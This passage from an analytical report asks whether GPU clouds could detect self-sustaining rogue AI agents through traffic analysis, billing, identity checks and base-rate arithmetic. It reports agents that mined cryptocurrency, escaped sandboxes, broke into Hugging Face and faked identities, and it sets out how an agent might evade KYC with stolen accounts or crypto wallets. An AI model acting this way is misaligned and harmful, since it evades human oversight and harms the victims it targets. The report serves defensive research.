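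| Copying the agent to another machine | An outgoing transfer as large as the model | Customers who back up a model or move to another cloud |

A model transfer might deserve a closer look if each new machine soon sent the model on to another. Few customers have a reason to do that, although a company that distributes its own model to many servers might.

### Recognising activity through encryption

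Researchers have learned much more from encrypted traffic by examining individual packets. The best-known study is Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). It relies on many services sending an answer token by token as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a small, constant amount to its length, so the packet sizes reveal roughly how long each piece of text is.

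McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each up to 100 times to 28 language models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall.

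They also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% if the eavesdropper settled for catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. For Microsoft's GPT-4o service, it was about 1%.

The 100% figure means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test at that setting. Because the test had at most 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 2.6 false alarms, while the classifier would have a 20% chance of catching the one real case, so its precision would be about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. A GPU cloud looking for one customer in thousands would face the same difficulty.

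*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 60,000 exchanges between users and ten open-weight models. A random forest identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also identified which of ten kinds of task, such as coding, research or bargaining, a team of two to five agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

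A smaller analysis in the same study shows which information the classifier needs to identify the model.

| Information about the traffic | Accuracy among ten models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 95.7% |
| Bursts (runs of packets in one direction) | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Packet timing | 66.5% |
| Rates | 47.8% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% |

Flow records contain only the totals, from which a provider can work out average rates. They lack the bursts and individual packet sizes that made the classifier accurate. A provider could capture every packet instead, but would have to process far more data for each customer.

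These accuracies also depend on the classifier having been trained on every possible answer. Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on the same ten models that they tested it on, and gave it the start and end of each exchange. A classifier trained to recognise tasks from agents organised in one way scored 52% on agents organised in another, compared with 83% when the organisation stayed the same. The study gives no false-positive rate for traffic from other models and tasks, which would make up most of the traffic a GPU cloud provider examined.

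Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried to identify individual agents from their traffic. They recorded traffic between users and 50 agents built for particular jobs, such as searching the scientific literature or drawing diagrams. A web search produces one burst of data for the results and another for the summary, while image generation produces a wait followed by one large transfer. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity and 1 is perfect. The median score for the 50 agents stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added agents the classifier had not been trained on.

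That is good evidence that agents produce recognisable traffic. But F1 depends on how common each agent is in the test, and it would be much lower if the agent were one customer in 12,000. The method also identifies which product is running, so it would give a rogue agent and a hobbyist the same label if both used OpenClaw.

### Whether a GPU cloud sees the same traffic

In most of these studies, the observer sits between a user and a model or agent, as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi does. A GPU cloud is equally well placed when a harness elsewhere sends requests to a rented GPU, because the requests and streamed replies pass through the cloud's network. The cloud could try to identify the model or the kind of task from that traffic. If the harness runs on the same machine as the model, the traffic stays inside the server.

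Zhang and colleagues' method is also limited here because it uses the link between an agent and its user, and a rogue agent may not have a user. The provider would then have to work from the agent's connections to websites and services, which depend on its task.

The websites that an agent visits can see more of its behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reviews ways for a site to recognise AI visitors. Some methods examine the opening messages of an encrypted connection, and others analyse typing, scrolling and mouse movements. One method only separates bots from humans, which is useful to a shop that wants human visitors but less useful to a GPU provider, because nearly all of a GPU server's traffic comes from software.

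These methods also raise a privacy problem, since the researchers present them as attacks on users. Zhang and colleagues guessed a person's line of work from the agents that person used. In a simulation with 12 groups of occupations, the right group was among their top three guesses 73.9% of the time. OpenAI and Microsoft have changed their services to reduce the leak that McDonald and Bar Or found. A cloud that analysed its customers' packets in this way would collect information that others in the industry are trying to hide, much of it about its customers' own users.

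### Why miners are easier to catch

Cloud providers have a good record of spotting cryptocurrency mining, another unwanted use of GPUs. Miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner receives newly created coins. A single GPU would hardly ever win, so most miners join a pool, a service that divides the puzzle and the reward among its members.

A cryptocurrency miner in a pool must keep receiving work from the pool and returning results, usually in small messages over a connection that stays open for hours. Pools publish their addresses so that miners can join, and security companies collect those addresses in lists. Many pools use the Stratum family of protocols, whose unencrypted messages have a recognisable format. A provider can match a pool's address from a flow record alone and confirm the match by scanning the machine's memory for mining software.

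A match is strong evidence because few GPU customers have a lawful reason to mine. The coins mined rarely cover the rent, so mining on a cloud mostly makes sense for someone using another person's account or money. Many providers also forbid mining in their terms. A provider can therefore act on a match without knowing the customer's motives.

Inference has no equivalent of the mining pool, because an agent with its own model doesn't need to report to any central service. Its tool calls use the same encrypted connections as ordinary web traffic. The closest thing to a shared address is the site it downloads the weights from, such as Hugging Face, but a large share of any GPU cloud's lawful customers use that site too.

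### ROME and the firewall

Network traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining has already exposed an AI agent's behaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers trained ROME, an experimental agent, on Alibaba Cloud servers. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. ROME could run code but was supposed to stay inside a sandbox.

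Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers at first thought that they had misconfigured their outgoing connections or that an outsider had broken in. But the violations recurred at irregular times, in several training runs.

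They found the cause by comparing the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself. It had used some of the GPUs for mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorised connection from a server to an outside machine. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

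The firewall detected the traffic, but only the training logs showed that an agent was responsible. The researchers had those logs because the agent was theirs. If a customer's machine had set off the same alerts, a cloud provider would have had good reason to suspect an intruder or a dishonest customer, and could have stopped the activity without learning that an AI was behind it.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

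In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were not supposed to have unrestricted internet access, but they reached the open internet through a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff noticed and when. The table combines that account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

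| Date | Who noticed | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A sweep of ports inside its research network | Staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI | An outage of the package server after heavy use by agents | Staff found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems, which it found largely with its own AI | It published a notice on 16 July |
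| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual requests involving identities and access rights | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune, and consisted of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it published its notice before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff discovered the connection three days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server.

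The agents used a sandbox on a third company's cloud, Modal, as a base for the whole campaign, according to Willison's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline. The sandbox belonged to a Modal customer running an application for cybersecurity tests. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by Willison, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left the application open, so that anyone on the internet could run code in it. He said the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

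Alerts from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems exposed the agents. Modal would have had a harder time recognising them, because the account belonged to a real customer and the application was built to run code for security tests, so unusual connections were expected. Flow records might have shown a change in the application's traffic during those days, but a new batch of legitimate tests could also have caused such a change.

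The agents' inference also ran on OpenAI's own GPUs rather than on Modal, and they used the sandbox to run commands and pass data along. The incident therefore shows that a cloud provider can host part of an agent's work without noticing, but it doesn't test whether a provider could find an agent's inference among its customers' workloads.

### What set off the alarms

In both cases, the alarms responded to acts that would have been suspicious from anyone. ROME's traffic broke a firewall's rules. OpenAI's agents searched a network for open ports, overloaded a server, made strange requests for access and entered another company's systems. Security teams already look for such acts because human intruders commit them. A victim may also complain to the cloud provider that hosts the attacker.

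Neither account suggests that anyone noticed an agent because of its inference. A rogue agent that rented a GPU, ran Qwen and earned its rent by translating documents or fixing software wouldn't set off these alarms. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's AI security tech lead, told ChinaTalk that better sandboxing and a team of people monitoring the models would have stopped the recent breakouts at OpenAI and elsewhere. Those precautions are up to whoever runs the agents, so they wouldn't help a GPU cloud with an agent that nobody operates.

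Existing security tools might still find a good share of rogue agents, because the agents might resort to crime. It is unclear whether a small model could earn enough honestly to pay for the computers it rents, and one that ran short of money might turn to fraud or theft. An agent that wanted more machines might break into them, as the models did in Palisade's test. A firewall could detect any of these attempts, or a victim could notice.

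Even then, somebody has to interpret the alert correctly. OpenAI's staff saw the port sweep on 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. They correctly traced it to a test of hacking ability, where a port sweep was not surprising, and let the test continue. GPU clouds also have customers who are professional security testers, and a provider that receives the same alert about one of them knows much less about what the customer is supposed to be doing than OpenAI knew about its own test.

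## What do sign-up, payment and billing records give away?

Hardware readings and network traffic show what a machine is doing, but a provider has to look at the customer's account to learn who is responsible for it. The account records what the customer said at sign-up, how it pays and what it has spent. Most GPU clouds already check these records for fraud, because stolen cards and unpaid bills cost them money.

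### How a provider scores a new account

A fraud team usually combines many weak signs into one score. An email address from a throwaway service is more suspicious than a company address that has been in use for years. A phone number may belong to an ordinary mobile contract or to an internet service that hands out numbers in bulk. The browser's version, language and screen size together provide a rough fingerprint of the customer's device. The IP address gives an approximate location and may show whether the connection comes from a home, a data centre or a proxy (a machine that relays other people's traffic).

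If the customer pays by card, the issuing bank can often confirm whether the billing address is right. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, the provider can look up the wallet's past transactions, which are public on most blockchains.

The provider also compares the new account with those it has banned. A customer who shares a device, card or wallet with three banned accounts will probably get a bad score, even if everything else looks ordinary. The provider then watches the first days of spending. A customer who starts as many expensive GPUs as possible in the first hour is worrying, because someone with a stolen card has to use it before the owner notices.

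Software turns these signs into a risk score, usually by learning from past accounts. If throwaway emails were far more common among customers who never paid than among those who did, the software weights them heavily. Most customers pass these checks without noticing them. Those with middling scores may have to provide more proof or accept a low spending limit, and the provider turns away those with the worst scores.

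The attack on Perplexity in autumn 2026 left many of the traces that such systems look for. The attacker used more than 40 accounts with throwaway email addresses, and about 290 IP addresses belonging to home and cloud proxies, according to Nexo Causal's *Perplexity diz que agente de IA autônomo tentou roubar credenciais de nuvem* (2026). At the attack's peak, it sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's AI agent platform detected the attack on 2 November because newly created accounts were probing the company's systems. The attacker failed to breach Perplexity but stole secrets from two other companies, according to Markovic's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

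The attacker was probably not a rogue agent, though. It used Cairn, an open-source program that directs AI agents towards a goal that an operator sets. Most of the traces also came from attacking a company on a large scale, whereas an agent that only wanted to rent one GPU would need one account and have no reason to probe anything.

### What the score predicts

Fraud software learns from events that lose the provider money or cause it trouble, such as chargebacks (when a cardholder disputes a charge and the bank takes the money back), unpaid bills, and account closures for mining, spam or hacking. It treats an account with no such event in its history as a good customer.

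A rogue agent that paid on time and attacked nobody would be in that group. If a provider had already served a few such agents without knowing it, its software would have learned to classify similar customers as safe.

The table gives a rough judgement of how the usual signs would apply to an agent that pays its own bills.

| Sign | What it helps to predict | What it says about a paying rogue agent |
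|---|---|---|
| Throwaway email or bulk phone number | Fake accounts | Little, because some lawful customers use them for privacy |
| Connection from a data centre or proxy | Attempts to hide a location | Little, because developers' scripts and office networks produce it too |
| Card that fails the bank's checks | Stolen cards | Nothing, if the payment is good |
| Link to a banned account | Repeat offenders | A lot, but only after someone has caught the agent once |
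| Sudden heavy spending | Stolen cards and passwords | Little, because one agent's bill can be small and steady |

GPU clouds don't usually publish how many sign-ups they refuse or how many of those refusals are mistakes. They may not know the second number, because an honest customer who is refused will often go to a competitor, and the provider will record a prevented fraud. Even a published error rate would measure how well the system finds people who don't pay, so it couldn't be used to estimate how often the system catches rogue agents.

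The provider also has little financial reason to check small customers closely. Someone who rented eight B300s with a stolen payment card could cost it about $2,080 a day. With a single 32 GB GPU, the loss would be $5.28 a day, or nothing if the customer had paid in advance.

Suppose 1,000 people sign up and each honest one would spend $70 a month, roughly Vast.ai's average. If ten are frauds who each use a 32 GB card for a week, the provider loses about $370. A document check that drives away 5% of the honest customers would cost the provider almost $3,500 in revenue every month. These proportions are invented, but they would have to be very different for the check to pay for itself.

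### Strange bills from lawful customers

Spending can be misleading, as the DN42 incident showed in May 2026, when an agent ran up a $6,531 Amazon bill in a day. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the operator had given the agent a deadline and full access to an AWS account. The agent chose servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers. It then applied its setup file repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole system.

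The agent had an operator, although its bill looked very much like a rogue agent's. The operator learned of the problem when the charge appeared on a payment card, and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed," according to chat logs.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency with an ordinary chatbot project, whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. It received a $14,000 charge for a single day, about a thousand times its usual monthly bill. Intruders had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the service that Perplexity's attacker was also after.

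Two of the oddest bills of the year came from a careless operator and a theft. Odd bills can also have harmless causes, such as a startup's product suddenly becoming popular or a researcher working to a deadline.

Billing data also arrives late. AWS's cost reports can run 24 hours behind, and its budget alerts use the same delayed figures. But its activity log records server launches within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, recommends setting alerts on launches of large servers and using budget alerts only as a safety net. He also suggests blocking expensive server types in accounts that agents use.

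These are sensible precautions against runaway spending, but they would do little to reveal a small rogue agent. It might launch one machine and spend $5.28 a day for months, and a personal agent left running on the same kind of GPU would produce an identical bill. An agent short of money might top up its balance in small, irregular amounts, as students also do.

### Checking who the customer is

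Payment and spending reveal little, so identity is the main thing left for providers to check. Identity checks vary between types of provider and within each type.

Large clouds usually ask for a payment card and a phone number. The card is an indirect identity check, because the bank that issued it had to identify its customer. New customers often can't start the bigger GPUs until they request a higher limit, and the provider may ask what they will use the GPUs for. Companies that want to pay by invoice normally go through a credit check and sign a contract.

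Specialist GPU clouds tend to know their big customers well, because a salesperson has negotiated with them. A customer who wants one GPU can often sign up online with a card or prepaid credit, without speaking to anyone. Marketplaces commonly use prepaid credit, and some accept cryptocurrency. A bank may never have checked the identity of a customer who pays in cryptocurrency, so unless the marketplace makes its own check, nobody has established who the customer is.

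A full KYC check goes further than any of these. The customer typically photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a live picture or video of their face. Software compares the face with the document. For a company, the provider may look up its registration and ask who owns it.

An identity check at sign-up comes closer than any other evidence to showing whether someone is responsible for an agent. If the check is sound, the provider has a real person to contact, and the police have someone to question. But the check shows only who signed up. The owner may later die or lose track of the agent, and the account will still be in the owner's name. A person might also open an account and leave an agent in full control of it.

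A missing identity check is not good evidence of a rogue agent, because some lawful customers have no suitable document and others don't like handing over personal information.

### Could an agent pass?

AISI's RepliBench is the best-known test of the skills that an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations include tests of buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial services require.

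UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are overall rates for tasks that also include obtaining a model's weights, copying them to a new machine and staying there, so they don't show how often models passed identity checks. The tasks were simplified versions of what an agent would face in reality, and AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions at the time.

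AISI found that the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at the later stages. However, Сизов's translation of a TechCrunch report describes paying for computing power as one of the hardest obstacles in AISI's tests, and says that agents' forged identity documents often looked like crude drawings made in Microsoft Paint. The two accounts may be describing different parts of the problem. Renting a server is easy for an agent that already has money and a working account, but an identity check could stop an agent from getting them.

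These results are old, and AISI doesn't appear to have published newer scores for identity checks. Models have improved quickly at related tasks, as Palisade's replication test showed, so a clumsy forgery from 2025 is a poor guide to what a model could produce at the end of 2026. But providers have also had time to improve their checks, and a live check is harder to fake than a picture uploaded to a form.

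In AISI's security tests in summer 2026, models from two companies adopted false identities on their own initiative, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026). RepliBench could not show this. The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the case of the open-source maintainer, the agent had to keep up a believable story in writing, but nobody asked it for identity documents. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent may lie about who it is without being told to, but weak evidence that it could pass a document check.

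Agents can also try again after a failure, but this helps them less than it would in a laboratory, because each attempt may leave an email address, a device fingerprint or a picture of a document that the provider can compare with the next attempt.

### Is payment the place to stop a rogue agent?

There is a reasonable case for looking for rogue agents at the point of purchase. An agent might earn money in many ways, some of them criminal, and no one can watch them all. But to turn the money into computing power, it has to buy GPU time from a business, which can ask who the customer is. A large group of agents would need many GPUs and would be easier to notice.

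The argument is convincing for a large group but less so for a single agent. An agent that needs only one GPU has to find only one provider among more than 200 GPU clouds and the private owners who rent out machines through marketplaces. If a few providers don't check carefully, the agent can rent from them, so the careful providers mainly protect themselves.

An agent could also avoid sign-up checks by using stolen accounts. Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security lead, has described how an agent could steal cloud passwords and start GPU servers at the victims' expense. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told TechCrunch that an agent inside an AI company might not need to rent anything, because it could find out which employees were on holiday and use their access keys. In both scenarios, the account belongs to a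 real customer or employee who has already passed any checks. The best hope of detection would be the owner noticing the charges, or a change in how the account behaves.

Сизов reports that some researchers expect money and identity checks only to delay rogue agents. That seems right if agents keep improving, though a delay would still be valuable if developers and governments used it.

### Paying from a wallet

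Cryptocurrency payments can bypass banks, which must identify their customers and can freeze accounts. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that anyone who can generate a cryptographic key pair can have a blockchain address. Software can generate the keys instantly, without anyone asking for a name. They argue that this makes access to cryptocurrency a dangerous capability in itself, since an agent can easily exchange it for other resources.

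Agents can hold and send money without an identity, and they already use wallets on a large scale. Free toolkits let an agent create a wallet and send payments, and a standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent for each request in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that AI agents have made 13 million payments on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain. The Spore.fun agents have paid their running costs from their own wallets.

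Whether this removes the obstacle depends on the seller. Marino and Juels point out that authorities can still exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, and at companies that hold customers' wallets for them. A GPU cloud sells a service, so it is one of the places where control is possible. Paying with a stablecoin from a wallet avoids the bank's identity check, but the provider can still ask for a passport, as it can when a customer pays by card.

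Many providers, however, rely on the bank's check and have no financial reason to replace it with one of their own when a customer pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. The payment is normally final, so the provider does not risk a chargeback. A fraud team could reasonably treat a customer who prepays in cryptocurrency as a lower risk than one with a doubtful card.

Some computing markets, known as permissionless, have no central company that decides who may rent. Software matches customers with machine owners and handles the payment, which may leave nobody with both the authority and the records to check a customer. These markets best support the view that wallets remove the obstacle. So far, the evidence comes from deliberate projects such as Spore.fun rather than from escaped agents, perhaps because the remaining steps are hard or because few agents have escaped.

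Blockchain payments, unlike card payments, leave a public record of amounts and addresses, although some services make the trail harder to follow. If investigators identified a rogue agent's wallet, any provider could search its records for payments from that address. Marino and Juels suggest extending the tools that already trace stolen cryptocurrency to look for harmful behaviour by agents too. Like file fingerprints, wallet tracing would work best on an agent that somebody had already found, because a new wallet with a short history might belong to anyone.

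### Proving whom an agent works for

Shops and banks face a similar problem with lawful agents. Daodu explains that when an agent places an order, the website can't tell whom it represents or whether that person approved the purchase. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later, complaining that it didn't identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that users approve every transaction, but they do so inside Muse, where Amazon can't see it. JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from its customers' accounts.

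A GPU cloud could also refuse any order it recognised as coming from an agent. But it would lose customers who rent GPUs through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a rogue agent has no reason to disclose that it is an agent.

Proof, an identity verification company in Boston, has proposed a more precise solution, x401. It lets a website require an agent to provide evidence of the person behind it before approving a transaction. That person has previously shown a government ID and given a biometric signature. A GPU cloud could use something like this to check whether anyone is accountable for an agent.

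The system would let owners of lawful agents clear themselves quickly. Providers could infer little about customers without the credential until most lawful customers had one, and few GPU customers are likely to have one yet. The system's value also depends on how often the person has to confirm. A signature given only at sign-up has the same weakness as a passport check, because it can remain valid after the owner stops paying attention. A provider that asked for a new signature every few months would have much better evidence that someone was still in charge.

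### Would US law require a check?

US law requires banks to identify their customers. It has no such general requirement for cloud companies, although they must obey sanctions and export controls.

The Department of Commerce's proposal of January 2024 would have changed that for foreign customers. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power, and foreign companies that resell their services, to run a customer identification programme. Under the programme, they would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, IP addresses and means of payment, verify the identity of anyone who was not American, and identify the real owners of any customer that was a company.

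A foreign customer with one GPU would fall under these rules. The proposal covers any service of any size, including free trials, on which customers can run software of their choice. It also contains a separate duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models that could help with cyberattacks, but that duty would not apply to an agent running inference on a 32 GB card.

American customers would not have to prove their identity in the same way, but providers would need a way to tell who was American. A rogue agent has no nationality, so its treatment would depend on the identity it claimed and how well the provider checked that claim. Each provider could design its own procedure, within limits, and Commerce could exempt providers that ran a good programme against abuse. The rules would not cover foreign clouds that didn't resell American services.

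Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The government removed the basis for the reports on AI training when it rescinded Executive Order 14110. But the identity checks rest on an older order, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, so Commerce could still bring them into force. For now, an American GPU cloud mostly decides for itself how much information to require from a customer who spends $160 a month.

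## How many lawful customers would be flagged for each rogue agent found?

A provider could combine its GPU readings, flow records and account records into a test that flags suspicious customers. The number of lawful customers flagged for each rogue agent found would depend on the test's error rates and on how common rogue agents are.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a test's precision (the share of its flags that are right) from the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. It is easiest to use with odds. If there is one rogue agent for every 9,999 lawful customers, the odds that a random customer is a rogue agent are 1 to 9,999. A flag changes those odds as follows:

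odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

The part in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the test is to flag a rogue agent than a lawful customer.

This example uses invented numbers, although the number of customers is close to the middle estimate of 480,000 for all GPU clouds. Suppose 50 of 500,000 customers are rogue agents, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 45 of the 50 agents and about 5,000 of the 499,950 lawful customers. Its precision is therefore about 0.9% (45 of 5,045 flags), and it flags about 111 lawful customers for each rogue agent it finds.

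Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

A flag is still informative, since a flagged customer is about 90 times as likely as the average customer to be a rogue agent. A customer without a flag is almost certainly lawful, since only five of the 495,000 unflagged customers are rogue agents, but almost every customer was lawful to begin with.

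These numbers cover the whole market. A marketplace with 14,000 active customers, as Vast.ai had in March, would have one or two rogue agents at this base rate. The test would flag about 140 of its lawful customers and would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no rogue agent.

### How low the false-positive rate would have to be

For half of the flags to be right, the test could flag only 45 of the 499,950 lawful customers. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one customer in 11,000.

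In the table, the 500,000 customers and the 90% sensitivity stay fixed while the other two numbers vary. The last three columns give the number of lawful customers flagged for each rogue agent found, with precision in brackets.

| False-positive rate | Lawful customers flagged | If there are 5 agents | If there are 50 agents | If there are 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 15,300 | 3,400 (0.03%) | 340 (0.3%) | 34 (2.9%) |
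| 1% | 5,000 | 1,111 (0.09%) | 111 (0.9%) | 11 (8.3%) |
| 0.1% | 500 | 111 (0.9%) | 11 (8.3%) | 1.1 (47%) |
| 0.01% | 50 | 11 (8.3%) | 1.1 (47%) | 0.1 (90%) |

If there are no rogue agents, every flag is wrong at any of these rates.

The top row is only for scale. Its false-positive rate comes from Rahman and Tajdari's search for AI training and is a share of half-minute windows rather than of customers. The rate also depends on the threshold the user sets for the classifier, which gives each window a probability of being training. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a provider would demand a high probability before flagging a paying customer. With a stricter threshold, the classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more of what the provider is looking for.

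A stricter threshold may be worthwhile even if it misses more agents, because sensitivity matters much less than the false-positive rate here. With 50 agents and a false-positive rate of 1%, a test that caught every agent would still flag 100 lawful customers for each one. If a stricter threshold caught only half of the agents but cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the test would flag 20 lawful customers for each agent caught.

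Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess a much higher number because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

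Axelsson then imagines an office with a couple of dozen computer users. Its machines log about 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised a false alarm for one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

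He also noted that nobody had studied how people react to false intrusion alarms, but that research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At a precision of 0.9%, a GPU cloud's staff would probably stop taking flags seriously, including the 45 correct ones.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because computers would produce ever more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Something similar could happen to GPU clouds. If the number of lawful customers doubled while the number of rogue agents stayed the same, precision would roughly halve.

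Heim and colleagues have the same worry about classifying workloads. They cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads of ten different designs, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high in production, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. They also doubt that the laboratory results would carry over, since researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They had in mind the few customers who can afford to train a frontier model. But among 500,000 customers, a 5% false-positive rate would mean 25,000 wrong flags, or more than 550 for each rogue agent found.

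Testing only the customers who run language models would probably leave most of the original 5,000 false alarms in place, because people who render video or generate images are easy to tell from an agent. Suppose a quarter of the 500,000 customers run language models, so that the 50 agents are among 125,000 customers. A false-positive rate of 1% in this group would produce 28 wrong flags per agent found, but the rate would probably be higher. If all the original false alarms came from this group, its false-positive rate would be 4%, and the number of wrong flags per agent found would not change.

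### Adding up weak signs

No single sign of a rogue agent is strong, but a provider can look for several at once. Suppose that three signs, such as bursts of GPU activity day and night, payment in cryptocurrency, and sign-up through a proxy, are each ten times as common among rogue agents as among lawful customers (an invented figure). If the signs are independent, the provider can multiply the three likelihood ratios to get 1,000. Odds of 1 to 9,999 that a customer is a rogue agent then become 1,000 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10, if the customer shows all three signs. A fourth independent sign of the same strength would make the odds about even.

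Signs are independent if a lawful customer who has one is no more likely than other lawful customers to have another, and the same is true among rogue agents. Real signs tend to occur together. For example, a hobbyist who hosts a personal agent for privacy is also more likely than most people to pay in cryptocurrency and use a proxy.

More lawful customers are flagged if the signs tend to occur together. Suppose that every rogue agent has all three signs and that 10% of lawful customers have each one. If the signs are independent, 0.1% of lawful customers, or 500, have all three. But if half of the lawful customers with the first sign also have the second, and half of those have the third, then 2.5%, or 12,500, have all three. The combined likelihood ratio is then 40 instead of 1,000, and the odds that a customer with all three signs is a rogue agent are 1 to 250.

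Some signs overlap almost completely. A provider that already has a GPU's power readings, for example, learns very little from its temperature.

Requiring several signs also means missing more agents. If each sign appears in 90% of rogue agents, independently, only 73% have all three.

A provider can count how many of its lawful customers have every sign, but it can't count how many rogue agents do, because it has no confirmed cases.

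One very specific sign could be more useful than a dozen vague ones. Suppose investigators recovered a rogue agent's harness, and 90% of its surviving copies contained a certain file that only one lawful customer in a million had. If the surviving copies made up one in 10,000 customers, finding the file would raise the odds that a customer was a rogue copy from 1:9,999 to about 90:1.

### Testing the same customers every day

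A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 500 customers per run, compared with 5,000 at 1%. But a provider would probably run its test more than once. If it ran the 0.1% test every day and each day's errors were independent, 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, of lawful customers (14,800 people) would be flagged at least once within 30 days. Within a year, 31% would be.

The effect is even stronger for a test that runs every 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per window, it would flag a lawful customer's machine more than 2,600 times in 30 days.

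This makes it hard to compare error rates from different industries. The payment company Stripe reports in *How we built it* that its fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Because that is a share of payments, a shopper who made 100 payments through Stripe would have nearly a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors were independent. The shopper can usually try another card, whereas a GPU customer whose machine goes offline may lose work.

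Daily testing also catches more rogue agents. A test with a 10% chance of flagging an agent on any given day would catch 96% of agents within a month. The provider could look only at customers flagged on at least three days out of 30. If the errors were independent, a daily false-positive rate of 0.1% would then cause about two lawful customers out of 500,000 to meet that threshold.

More days of data remove only accidental errors, and the errors that matter most here are correlated from one day to the next. A researcher's strange experiment might cause one flag and never happen again, so the three-day rule would filter it out. But if a hobbyist's personal agent is flagged on Monday because it works all night and calls tools in bursts, it will probably be flagged again on Tuesday.

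### What it would cost to check the flags

Staff would need about 1,670 hours to review 5,000 flagged lawful customers at 20 minutes each, which is roughly a year's work for one person.

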